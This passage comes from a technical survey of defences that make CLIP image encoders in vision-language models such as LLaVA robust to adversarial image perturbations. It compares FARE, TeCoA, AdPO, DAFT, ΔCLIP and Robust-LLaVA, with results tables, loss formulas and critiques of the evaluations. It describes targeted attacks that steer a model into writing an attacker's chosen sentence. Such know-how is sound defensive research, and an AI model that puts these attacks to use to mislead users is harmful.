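The table gives average accuracy over 13 zero-shot datasets and LLaVA-1.5 7B's caption scores on COCO. The attacker has the fine-tuned encoder's weights and computes gradients through the defended model.

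| Image encoder | Training budget | Zero-shot, clean (%) | Zero-shot, 4/255 (%) | COCO, clean (CIDEr) | COCO, 4/255 (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 73.1 | 0.0 | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0 | 27.0 | 98.4 | 30.3 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0 | 20.5 | 109.9 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2 | 31.9 | 88.3 | 35.3 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1 | 32.4 | 102.4 | 40.9 |

FARE has a clear advantage on clean images, about seven points of zero-shot accuracy for either training budget. Its half-point lead under attack at 4/255 is not clear evidence of greater robustness, because nearly all of it comes from PCAM, the two-answer dataset that also raised FARE's average in the comparison with QT-AFT. FARE scored 50.0% on PCAM with clean images and 50.2% under attack, about what random guessing would give. Without PCAM, the two methods tie at about 31% under attack.

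FARE is also less robust than TeCoA to attacks larger than those used in training. With a training budget of 2/255, it trailed TeCoA by 6.5 points against attacks of 4/255. With ViT-B/32 encoders trained at 1/255, accuracy at 4/255 was 2.9% for FARE and 9.6% for TeCoA.

TeCoA still does much better than FARE on the classes it was trained on. On ImageNet at 4/255, the TeCoA encoder trained at that budget reached 44.3% and the FARE encoder 33.3%. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, describe the same split between methods that rely on class names and methods that hold image embeddings steady. Their method, CARE, trains one encoder of each kind side by side. An extra loss term makes the TeCoA encoder match the FARE encoder's clean embeddings, and another makes the FARE encoder match the TeCoA encoder's similarity scores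 on clean images. The final model is a running average of both encoders' weights. Without the extra terms, the encoders tend to diverge, which makes averaging them unstable. Nguyen and colleagues report that the combined encoder outperforms either one trained alone.

In generative models, FARE's lead over TeCoA is largest in captioning. On VQAv2 with image perturbations of 4/255, LLaVA scored 30.5% with FARE and 31.7% with TeCoA, though FARE led by five points on clean images. The FARE encoder also worked in the larger LLaVA-1.5 13B without further training. On clean COCO images, that model scored 101.4 with FARE and 88.2 with TeCoA, compared with 119.1 with the original encoder.

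FARE also stopped the transfer attacks described earlier. On the images that had cut LLaVA's COCO score to 25.5, LLaVA scored 108.8 with the FARE encoder. The attacker here doesn't know about the defence or have its weights, so this test is much easier to pass than those in the table.

### Targeted attacks

Schlarmann and colleagues also ran the 10,000-step targeted attacks, which had always succeeded against the original LLaVA, on versions with the fine-tuned encoders. At 2/255, none of the 150 attempts per encoder succeeded. At 4/255, the attacks succeeded against the encoders trained at 2/255 in 3 of 150 attempts for FARE and 5 of 150 for TeCoA, but never against the encoders trained at 4/255.

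FARE's strongest result against altered images on the web is that none of 150 attacks succeeded, although TeCoA does equally well. This result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. An attack counts as successful only if the model writes the attacker's exact sentence, so a failed attack can still make the answer wrong. For example, when a photograph of people in a boat on a river was attacked, LLaVA with FARE described people standing around a pile of boxes instead of writing the attacker's claim about vaccines.

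### What FARE fails to preserve

Even without an attack, LLaVA with FARE captioned the boat photograph wrongly, describing people pulling a sled. Such losses are more uneven than an average would show. The table compares the original encoder with FARE on clean images. The first five rows give zero-shot accuracy, and the other three give LLaVA's results.

| Test on clean images | Original CLIP | FARE, trained at 2/255 | FARE, trained at 4/255 |
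|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects (CalTech101) | 83.3 | 84.8 | 84.7 |
| Pet breeds | 93.2 | 91.1 | 87.1 |
| Car models | 77.9 | 70.5 | 63.8 |
| Flower species | 79.2 | 70.6 | 58.1 |
| Satellite photographs (EuroSAT) | 62.6 | 25.4 | 18.3 |
| Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | 37.1 | 31.9 | 27.6 |
| Hallucinated objects (POPE, F1 score) | 84.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 |
| Science questions with images (SQA-I) | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.3 |

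FARE largely preserves the original model's performance on common objects and science questions, but not on EuroSAT, where the model must name the type of land in a satellite photograph. It scored 18.3% there, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. TeCoA trained at 4/255, the method FARE improves on, scored higher, at 22.5%. A likely reason for FARE's low score is that its loss controls the embeddings only on the training images from ImageNet, which are mostly ordinary photographs of objects, so it does not constrain the embeddings of images that look very different.

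POPE tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is in a picture. The F1 score falls both when the model reports absent objects and when it misses ones that are there. With FARE, the score drops from 84.5 to 76.3 on images that no one has attacked, so a user who installs FARE to avoid false descriptions under attack gets more of them on ordinary pictures. TeCoA produces more still, with a score of 72.2.

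Training at 2/255 instead of 4/255 reduces the average loss of clean zero-shot accuracy from 12.0 points to 6.1, but it also lowers LLaVA's COCO score under attack at 4/255 from 40.9 to 31.0. No setting in these experiments kept both the clean performance of the original encoder and the robustness of the 4/255 version.

Schlarmann and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only models that use CLIP, defended only the image side, and did not study how the new encoder affects instruction following. They also found fewer harmful replies to jailbreak images, but they call that test preliminary.

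### AdPO: preferring the description of the clean image

FARE treats all changes in the embedding alike, whether or not they would alter what a generative model writes. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) instead trains on the written output, using preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of replies. It makes the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a fixed copy of the original model.

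In AdPO, the model produces both replies itself:

1. Attack a training image as in FARE, by pushing its embedding away from the original.
2. Ask a small generative VLM to describe the clean image x and the attacked image z. The first description, w, is the preferred reply and the second, r, is the rejected one.
3. Compute the loss and update only the image encoder.

The preference part of the loss is

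L₁ = −log σ( β · [ log( p(w | x) / p₀(w | x) ) − log( p(r | z) / p₀(r | z) ) ] )

Here p₀ is the probability under the original model, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and β is 0.1. At the start of training both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the encoder changes so that w becomes twice as probable and r half as probable, the loss falls to 0.626.

L₁ discourages the wrong description of an attacked image without encouraging the right one. A second term therefore rewards the model for giving the clean image's description when it sees the attacked image:

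L₂ = −[ c₁ · log p(w₁ | z) + c₂ · log p(w₂ | w₁, z) + … ]

Each weight c is the probability that the model currently gives to that token, treated as a constant. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets about a hundredth of the weight of a near-certain one, which stops training from forcing the model to produce words to which it gives very low probability. When Liu and colleagues set all the weights to 1, which is ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 70.0% on clean images and from 52.3% to 41.1% under attack.

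Running a full-sized language model at every training step would take a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues train with TinyLLaVA, which combines CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder with a language model of 450 million parameters. The trained encoder is then used in LLaVA-1.5 7B. They trained on ImageNet without labels for two epochs, with perturbations of up to 2/255. They compare AdPO with the FARE encoder trained at the same limit, but the comparison should also include the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, because it is more robust.

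| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 7B | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |
| AdPO, trained at 2/255 | 115.3 | 68.9 | 47.6 | 73.6 | 52.3 | 37.6 |

AdPO loses almost no clean performance on COCO and POPE. Its clean COCO score is within 0.2 points of the original encoder's 115.5, and its POPE score is 83.7, against 84.5. Its gain in robustness is smaller than the paper's comparison suggests. Under attacks at 4/255, AdPO leads the weaker FARE encoder by 16.6 points on COCO, but the stronger one by only 6.7.

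The attacks may also have differed. The FARE scores are identical to those published by Schlarmann and colleagues, whose attack on question answering included an extra round that aimed for fixed wrong answers. Liu and colleagues do not mention that round in describing their own attack. If they left it out, AdPO's lead on VQAv2 is partly due to an easier test.

AdPO also worked on models with other image encoders. On clean COCO images, Qwen2.5-VL scored 124.8 with AdPO and 118.5 with FARE, compared with 124.3 for the original model. Under attack, it scored 78.3 with AdPO and 61.8 with FARE. Results on InternVL3.5 and BLIP-2 were similar.

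Liu and colleagues ran targeted attacks at 4/255 using five target sentences, each on 20 images. None of the 100 attempts succeeded against AdPO, and three succeeded against FARE trained at 2/255. They also found that attacks often worked when the target sentence was close to what the picture showed, a weakness that this kind of test can miss. In one case, AdPO's caption changed from people walking down a busy street to people playing there. In another, a woman's white frisbee became a white plate. Users are less likely to notice such errors than an unrelated warning about the stock market. Schlarmann and colleagues mostly chose sentences unrelated to their pictures, so FARE's perfect score in their test may not extend to subtle changes either.

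Malik and colleagues argue that staying compatible with CLIP limits how robust any of these encoders can become, including AdPO's.

### DAFT: adding captions to FARE

DAFT (dual adversarial fine-tuning) keeps FARE's loss and adds captions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, argue that holding image embeddings steady is not enough against attacks that target the link between image and text. They present DAFT as the first method to use descriptive captions in adversarial training, although QT-AFT had already combined captions with FARE's loss in 2025. DAFT uses COCO's human-written captions, whereas QT-AFT used generated ones. DAFT also contrasts each image with a single wrong caption.

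For an attacked image z, let t⁺ be its own caption and t⁻ the most similar of the other captions in the batch. The loss is

L = max( cos(φ(z), ψ(t⁻)) − cos(φ(z), ψ(t⁺)) + 0.2, 0 ) + 0.5 · ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

The first term is zero when the correct caption's similarity exceeds that of the closest wrong caption by at least 0.2. If the similarities are 0.25 and 0.20, the gap is only 0.05, so the term is 0.15.

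DAFT's robustness depends heavily on the choice of wrong caption. When Wang and colleagues instead used the least similar caption in the batch, zero-shot accuracy under attack at 2/255 was 0.2%, compared with 38.9% for DAFT. They attribute this to the encoder having little left to learn, because the image already matches the right caption better than such an easy alternative.

Wang and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 encoders on COCO with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and retrained the competing methods on the same images. The table shows averages over 11 classification datasets, two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. The captioning and question-answering results use LLaVA-1.5 7B.

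| Encoder | Zero-shot, clean (%) | Zero-shot, 4/255 (%) | Captions, clean (CIDEr) | Captions, 4/255 (CIDEr) | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.4 | 0.0 | 102.4 | 3.1 | 55.3 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA | 40.4 | 16.5 | 64.7 | 20.9 | 43.0 | 21.3 |
| FARE | 58.3 | 21.6 | 82.7 | 30.6 | 48.1 | 23.6 |
| DAFT | 57.4 | 23.0 | 80.8 | 32.7 | 47.5 | 24.5 |

DAFT gains one or two points over FARE under attack and loses a similar amount on clean images. This is consistent with the small effect of captions in the earlier experiments. Part of its captioning gain on COCO may come from training on captions written in the same style as those used for scoring, which only DAFT does. Its lead at 4/255 was 2.9 points on COCO but 1.2 on Flickr30k, the other captioning dataset.

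Training on COCO, which has captions and more varied scenes, did not solve the problem with EuroSAT's satellite photographs either. Clean accuracy on them fell from 63.1% to 16.3% with DAFT and to 10.1% with FARE.

Wang and colleagues also tried to show that captions work better than class names within the same framework. With class names in place of captions, average zero-shot accuracy under attack at 2/255 dropped from 38.9% to 26.5%, and the average caption score from 41.5 to 26.3. These results and the one for question answering are identical to those reported elsewhere in the paper for PMG-AFT, a separate method that trains on class names and stays close to the original CLIP's predictions. If the comparison reuses PMG-AFT's results, the two methods differ in more than the text, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the captions. The comparison with FARE isolates it better,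 because FARE is DAFT without the caption term.

Wang and colleagues state limits similar to FARE's. They tested only CLIP-based models, their method changes only the image encoder, and applying it requires access to the model's weights. They also consider COCO small for a caption dataset and expect more and better captions to improve the results.

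## Adversarial training of the whole model

The defences described so far change CLIP's image encoder and leave the rest of the generative model unchanged. This is convenient, but Malik and colleagues argue that it limits how robust the model can become. The alternative is to train a robust encoder at length on attacked images, without tying it to CLIP's embeddings, and then train the generative model to work with it.

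### The argument against staying close to CLIP

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, made an earlier version of the argument. It has four steps:

1. A replacement encoder for a finished generative VLM must produce features similar to CLIP's.
2. Defenders therefore restrict the fine-tuning, as FARE does with its distance penalty and its two epochs of training.
3. Strong robustness requires large changes to an encoder's features, which it can learn only through long training on varied attacked images.
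4. An encoder that must stay compatible with CLIP therefore ends up less robust than it could be. If the language model is trained with the new encoder, compatibility is no longer necessary.

The third step is weak because nothing in FARE's loss rules out a perfectly robust encoder, which would map every version of a photograph within the perturbation budget to the original CLIP embedding of that photograph. The loss would require two different embeddings for the same attacked image only if that image were within the budget of two photographs, and different photographs are almost never that similar. Any limit must therefore come from how hard such an encoder is to learn. In FARE's trials, a higher learning rate made the encoder more robust but less accurate on clean images, which suggests that the two goals conflict in practice. The trials don't show whether the cause is training the encoder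 to match CLIP's embeddings or the short training on ImageNet.

### Double Visual Defense

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained on adversarial images during both CLIP's pretraining and LLaVA's instruction tuning, the stage at which the model learns to answer questions and follow instructions about pictures. They trained their encoder, ΔCLIP, on DataComp-1B, a very large collection of captioned images from the web. Half of the training captions came from the web, and a model wrote the rest.

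The training first produces a text encoder on clean data and then keeps it fixed. For attacked image zᵢ and its caption tᵢ, the main loss is

L = −log [ exp( cos(φ(zᵢ), ψ(tᵢ)) / τ ) / Σₖ exp( cos(φ(zᵢ), ψ(tₖ)) / τ ) ] − log [ exp( cos(φ(zᵢ), ψ(tᵢ)) / τ ) / Σₖ exp( cos(φ(zₖ), ψ(tᵢ)) / τ ) ]

The first term has the same form as TeCoA's loss, with the captions in the batch in place of 1,000 class names. The second term does the matching in reverse, training the model to pick the image in the batch that belongs to each caption. The attack makes images match the wrong captions. An additional loss trains the model to write captions.

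To save computation, most of the training uses small images and weak attacks:

| Stage | Image size | PGD rounds | Budget | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The second defence uses PGD during instruction tuning to run the untargeted attack on the model's written answers inside the training loop. The encoder also continues training, at one-twentieth of the rest of the model's learning rate.

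The table separates the two defences, using the attack pipeline of Schlarmann and colleagues on 500 images per dataset.

| Model | COCO, clean (CIDEr) | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean (%) | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE, trained at 4/255 | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
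| LLaVA with ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| The same, with instruction tuning attacked at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| The same, with instruction tuning attacked at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. Instruction tuning on adversarial images adds a few points in most comparisons and 11.3 points on VQAv2 at 8/255, but the model trained at 8/255 loses 11.5 points on clean COCO images.

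Adversarial instruction tuning matters more against targeted attacks with a large budget. *Double Visual Defense* tested six target sentences on ten images each, using 5,000 steps of APGD and changes of up to 16/255. The attacks succeeded in 65% of attempts against FARE and 55% against LLaVA with ΔCLIP alone, so ΔCLIP alone gave little more protection than FARE. Adding adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255 reduced the rate to 3.3%, or two attempts out of 60. Some of the images crafted against the tuned models contained visible fragments of the target sentence, possibly because drawing the words was the easiest way to make the model write them.

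ΔCLIP also avoids much of FARE's unevenness in zero-shot classification. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 74.8% on clean images and 60.0% under attack at 4/255, compared with 70.8% and 35.4% for FARE. On car models, it scored 91.7% and 88.0%, while FARE scored 63.8% and 12.7%. ΔCLIP still did poorly on the satellite photographs in EuroSAT, where its clean accuracy was 37.8%, well below the original CLIP's 61.4%, and its accuracy under attack was 5.0%, worse than guessing.

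### Robust-LLaVA

Training such an encoder takes a lot of compute, but others can reuse it. *Robust-LLaVA* used two existing image classifiers as encoders. Both came from AdvXL, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) presented in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* as a way to make adversarial training practical for very large models and datasets. The classifiers were trained first on adversarially perturbed web images, with targets from CLIP's text encoder, and then on perturbed ImageNet images. *Robust-LLaVA* then trained LLaVA around each encoder in the usual way, without further attacks.

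With the larger encoder, LLaVA scored 76.6 on COCO captions under attack at 4/255, compared with 35.1 for FARE. On VQAv2, the scores were 49.3% and 28.9%. But on clean images, the new model was often worse than FARE. It scored 110.4 on COCO, compared with 117.3 for FARE. On questions about text in images, it scored 24.3%, compared with 33.4% for FARE and 44.1% for the original CLIP.

Giving LLaVA both a robust encoder and the original CLIP restored the clean COCO score to 125.9, but under a simpler APGD attack at 4/255 the score fell from 93.2 with the robust encoder alone to 18.1 with both. Pairing the robust encoder with a FARE encoder instead gave 64.8 under this attack. An attacker can concentrate on the weaker encoder, so the combination is only about as robust as that encoder.

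### A linear test for choosing an encoder

Training LLaVA around every candidate encoder would be slow. Malik and colleagues therefore use a cheaper test, which *Robust-LLaVA* had introduced in a similar form:

1. Keep the candidate encoder φᵣ and CLIP's image encoder φ₀ fixed.
2. Train a matrix W on ImageNet images so that Wφᵣ(x) points in the same direction as φ₀(x), by minimising 1 − cos(φ₀(x), Wφᵣ(x)).
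3. Use Wφᵣ(x) with CLIP's text embeddings for zero-shot classification.
4. Attack the images with ten rounds of PGD at 1/255 and measure the accuracy.

A matrix can rotate, stretch and combine features, but it can't recover information the encoder has discarded. A high score therefore means that the encoder already represents the distinctions CLIP makes, although in different coordinates, and preserves them under attack. LLaVA can learn the new coordinates during its own training.

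In the earlier version of the test, the two AdvXL encoders reached robust accuracies of 40% to 85% across six datasets. Smaller encoders trained only on attacked ImageNet images stayed below 60% on all of them. LLaVA's later results followed the same pattern. But only three of the tested encoders were used in LLaVA, and the weakest of them was also much smaller and had been trained on far less data. The test can evidently identify a poor encoder, but there is little evidence that it can rank good ones. The published comparison also leaves out the encoder that Malik and colleagues eventually chose.

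### The encoder comparison

That encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, was trained on attacked web images and their captions but did not go through the final ImageNet stage. It is a ViT-L/14, the same size as the original CLIP and FARE encoders. Malik and colleagues also retrained FARE on 336 × 336 images to match the resolution of the other encoders.

The table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. The attack, the strongest in the paper, targets several correct answers in turn, then is repeated at higher numerical precision on the images that withstood it.

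| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 7B | Captions, clean (CIDEr) | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, attacked ImageNet images only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G, web images then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, web images only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
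| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| Original CLIP with adversarial instruction tuning | 54.8 | under 1 | 36.6 | under 1 |

AdvXLCLIP-L triples FARE's caption score under attack and does better on clean images. It also beats AdvXL-G, which has over three times as many parameters, probably because AdvXL-G was trained on ImageNet in its final stage. Training on class labels narrows what an encoder represents, as it did with TeCoA. On questions about text in images, clean accuracy was 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 22.6% with AdvXL-G.

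LLaVA also falsely reports fewer objects with the robust encoder than with FARE. On POPE, it scored 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84.8 after adversarial instruction tuning, compared with 77.1 with FARE and 86.4 with the original CLIP.

Malik and colleagues also compared their models with AdPO. AdPO improved on FARE, but both were much less robust than their models under the strongest attack. Malik and colleagues take this as confirmation that staying compatible with CLIP limits how robust a model can become.

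### When adversarial instruction tuning helps

Malik and colleagues apply the attack only in the second of LLaVA's two training stages. The first stage trains the connector between the image encoder and the language model, and the second trains the connector and the language model on instructions. They use three PGD steps with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and keep the encoder frozen.

This tuning adds 1.9 points on captions and 4.3 on questions, a small gain compared with that from the encoder. The gain disappears under a simpler APGD attack at 4/255. It does seem to be real under the strongest attack, where it appeared on both COCO and VQAv2 at each of three budgets.

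The loss in performance on clean images is less certain. Malik and colleagues report that the average caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1. But their scores for the two datasets, 112.8 and 64.8, average 88.8, which would make the loss about seven points instead of four.

The same tuning cut the clean caption score of a model built on the ordinary CLIP encoder from 100.3 to 54.8 and added no robustness. *Double Visual Defense* reports the same failure and describes the resulting model as completely crashed. Malik and colleagues conclude that a robust encoder must come first, because the tuning otherwise disrupts the connection between image and text. A plausible explanation is that small image changes can move ordinary CLIP features almost anywhere. The language model then has to produce the right answer from features that contain little information about the picture, and it can lower its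 loss by relying on the picture less, which would also make its answers on clean images worse.

Updating the encoder during this stage also made the model less robust. The caption score under the strongest attack dropped from 43.5 to 35.1, although clean performance rose slightly. When the attack ran in both stages of LLaVA's training, updating the encoder lowered the score from 42.0 to 36.8. Malik and colleagues infer that the update damages robust features learned in pretraining. The instruction data are far less varied than the web images that produced those features, and a three-round attack only roughly approximates the attacks the encoder must resist.

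*Double Visual Defense* updated its encoder and still improved robustness, perhaps because the learning rate was very low. It did not test a fixed encoder, which might have given better results.

Malik and colleagues get their best results by exactly preserving the features of an encoder that is already robust, which complicates the original argument. Their objection is therefore to preserving the features of a fragile encoder.

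### How fair the comparison is

Malik and colleagues matched encoder size and image resolution, so neither explains AdvXLCLIP-L's lead over FARE. They say that all the encoders went through LLaVA's standard training, but they also call FARE a plug-and-play baseline, so it is unclear whether the language model used with FARE was adapted to its encoder in the same way.

The encoders still differ in their pretraining data and in how long they trained on attacked images. FARE starts from OpenAI's CLIP and sees 2.6 million attacked images, while large-scale adversarial pretraining uses billions. A fair test of the supposed ceiling would train with FARE's loss on the same web images for as long. Another test would train an encoder briefly on ImageNet, without any link to CLIP, and then fit LLaVA to it. The closest result comes from the ViT-B/16 encoder, which has no link to CLIP and did worse than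 FARE under the strongest attack. It is a smaller model, but its result shows that independence from CLIP is not enough.

Malik and colleagues also conclude that pretraining on images with text matters more than scale alone. They did not test a large encoder with equally extensive adversarial training on images alone, so they can't separate the effect of pretraining with text from the effect of scale.

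The comparison between ΔCLIP and FARE in *Double Visual Defense* is less even. ΔCLIP uses the larger ViT-H/14 design and 336 × 336 images, while the FARE encoder uses ViT-L/14 and 224 × 224 images. ΔCLIP's last training stage also uses a perturbation budget of 8/255, twice FARE's. Pretraining data also affect accuracy on clean images. An ordinary CLIP model trained on a different web collection recognises 89.6% of car models, compared with 77.9% for OpenAI's version of the same size, so ΔCLIP's 91.7% has little to do with its defence.

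The experiments show that large-scale adversarial pretraining gives a much better encoder than brief fine-tuning on ImageNet, but they leave open whether closeness to CLIP's embeddings is what limits FARE.

### Costs

Wang and colleagues, who developed DAFT, reject adversarial training from scratch as impractical because it needs so much computation and data. Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU processors. If we count each attack round as one extra pass and adjust for image size, ΔCLIP's three training stages equal ordinary training on about 7 billion images of 224 × 224 pixels, compared with 28 million for FARE. ΔCLIP therefore needed roughly 260 times as much computation as FARE, or about 500 times after allowing for its larger encoder.

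The encoder only has to be trained once. Malik and colleagues used encoders whose weights are public, so others can start from them. Adapting LLaVA takes much less compute than training the encoder. In *Double Visual Defense*, instruction tuning against attacks at 8/255 took about a day and a half on 32 GPUs.

The lasting drawback is that the encoder no longer fits into existing models. A FARE encoder worked in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA without further training, whereas an encoder with its own embedding space requires new training for every generative model that uses it. *Double Visual Defense* presents its models as drop-in replacements for CLIP and LLaVA, but that applies to replacing either system as a whole, not to putting ΔCLIP's image encoder into a finished LLaVA. Retraining a much larger model could cost far more than retraining LLaVA did.

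Some loss of accuracy on clean images also remains. On questions about text in images, accuracy fell from 42.9% with the original CLIP to 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 36.3% after adversarial instruction tuning. A larger version of the encoder nearly matched the original CLIP on those questions, at 42.3%, and its COCO score of 122.7 was slightly above the original's 121.3. Its COCO score still fell to 57.2 under the strongest attack at 8/255.

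## Consistency as a training penalty

Several other defences share FARE's principle of treating the clean and attacked versions of an image alike, but use a different output or a different reference. They add a consistency penalty to the training loss, which has the general form

max over z of D( f(z), a(x) )

Here f(z) is the output of the model being trained for an attacked version z of the image x, and D measures how far apart two outputs are. The reference output a(x) is called the anchor. FARE's anchor is the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, which never changes. Other methods use the clean-image output of the model being trained, which changes during training, or the original model's class probabilities.

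### Consistency and correctness

A model is consistent if it gives similar outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image, even if those outputs don't match what the image shows. An encoder that maps every image to the same point is perfectly consistent, because no attack can move its embeddings, but it gives every image the same label. With ten equally common classes, it would be right 10% of the time, with or without an attack. FARE's results on PCAM, the dataset with two possible answers, looked much like this.

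*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a model that ignores its input does better under attack than one that is always right on clean inputs. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive at intervals of ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no errors on clean inputs but is wrong on every attacked one, because an attacker can always push the input into the next interval. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, whether or not they are attacked. This conflict rarely arises with photographs, because changing pixels by a few levels does not turn a cat into a dog.

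The same work splits the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change could push across the decision boundary. In the example, the exact classifier has a natural error of 0 and a boundary error of 1, while the constant classifier has a natural error of ½ and a boundary error of 0. A consistency penalty addresses only the boundary error, so something else has to keep the natural error low.

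### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

L = −log p_y(x) + β · max over z of KL( p(x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is the usual classification loss on the clean image, where p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class. The second term measures the difference from the model's own prediction for the clean image, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q, the KL divergence is the sum of pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) over the classes.

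The table uses the earlier cat photograph to show how the terms interact. It compares the model from that example with two invented alternatives, using β = 6.

| Model | "Cat", clean | "Cat", attacked | Clean loss | KL divergence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but fragile | 0.917 | 0.083 | 0.09 | 2.00 | 12.09 |
| Slightly less confident, robust | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
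| Same answer for every image | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

The robust model has the lowest loss, but the constant model has a far lower loss than the fragile one. So if training can't find a robust solution, a heavy penalty pushes the model towards vague predictions. With β below about 0.3, the fragile model would have a lower loss than the constant one.

Experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, show the same trade-off. As Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5, accuracy under PGD at about 8/255 rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered the TRADES figure only to 56.4%.

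### Adversarial logit pairing

An older consistency penalty failed against a longer attack. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained a classifier on clean and attacked versions of each image with the correct labels. They added a penalty on the distance between the two versions' logits, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and targeted attacks of at most ten steps, they reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty.

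Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the released model with the same perturbation budget. Raising the number of attack steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 lowered the model's accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The re-evaluation therefore shows that the released model was not robust, but it did not directly test the model that scored 27.9%.

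Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found a similar collapse in another released model, on Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy was 31.8% under a ten-step attack, 10.0% under 400 larger steps, and 3.6% when they repeated the longer attack from 100 random starting points. They found some benefit from the penalty in other experiments. Adding it to training that used only attacked images raised robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 16.3% to 16.5%, but lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

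Their most telling result is for clean logit pairing, a variant that Kannan and colleagues had also proposed. It penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, which usually show different things. This gives the model no information about attacks. Yet on handwritten digits, a model trained this way had 62.4% accuracy under a standard PGD attack. Its accuracy fell to 4.1% when the attack used larger steps and 10,000 random starts.

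### How the penalty can mislead an attack

PGD follows the slope of the loss, so it can fail for two very different reasons. There may be no harmful image within the budget, or the slope may not lead to one. In an invented example, an attacker adds a fixed pattern to an image at a strength of zero to four levels:

| Strength of the pattern | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

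An attack that starts from the clean image and takes small steps climbs to the low peak in the loss at strength 1 and stays near it. An attack that starts at strength 3 reaches the high loss at strength 4, exposing a weakness that the model already had but the first attack missed.

A consistency penalty can produce a bumpy loss surface because training measures the penalty only on images that a short attack finds. Training can lower the penalty equally well by making the model's outputs steady across all allowed perturbations or by making them uneven enough that the attack stops early. Engstrom et al. and Mosbach et al. plotted the loss around test images and found bumpier surfaces in models trained with logit pairing. This bumpiness is one form of obfuscated gradients, a broader problem in testing defences.

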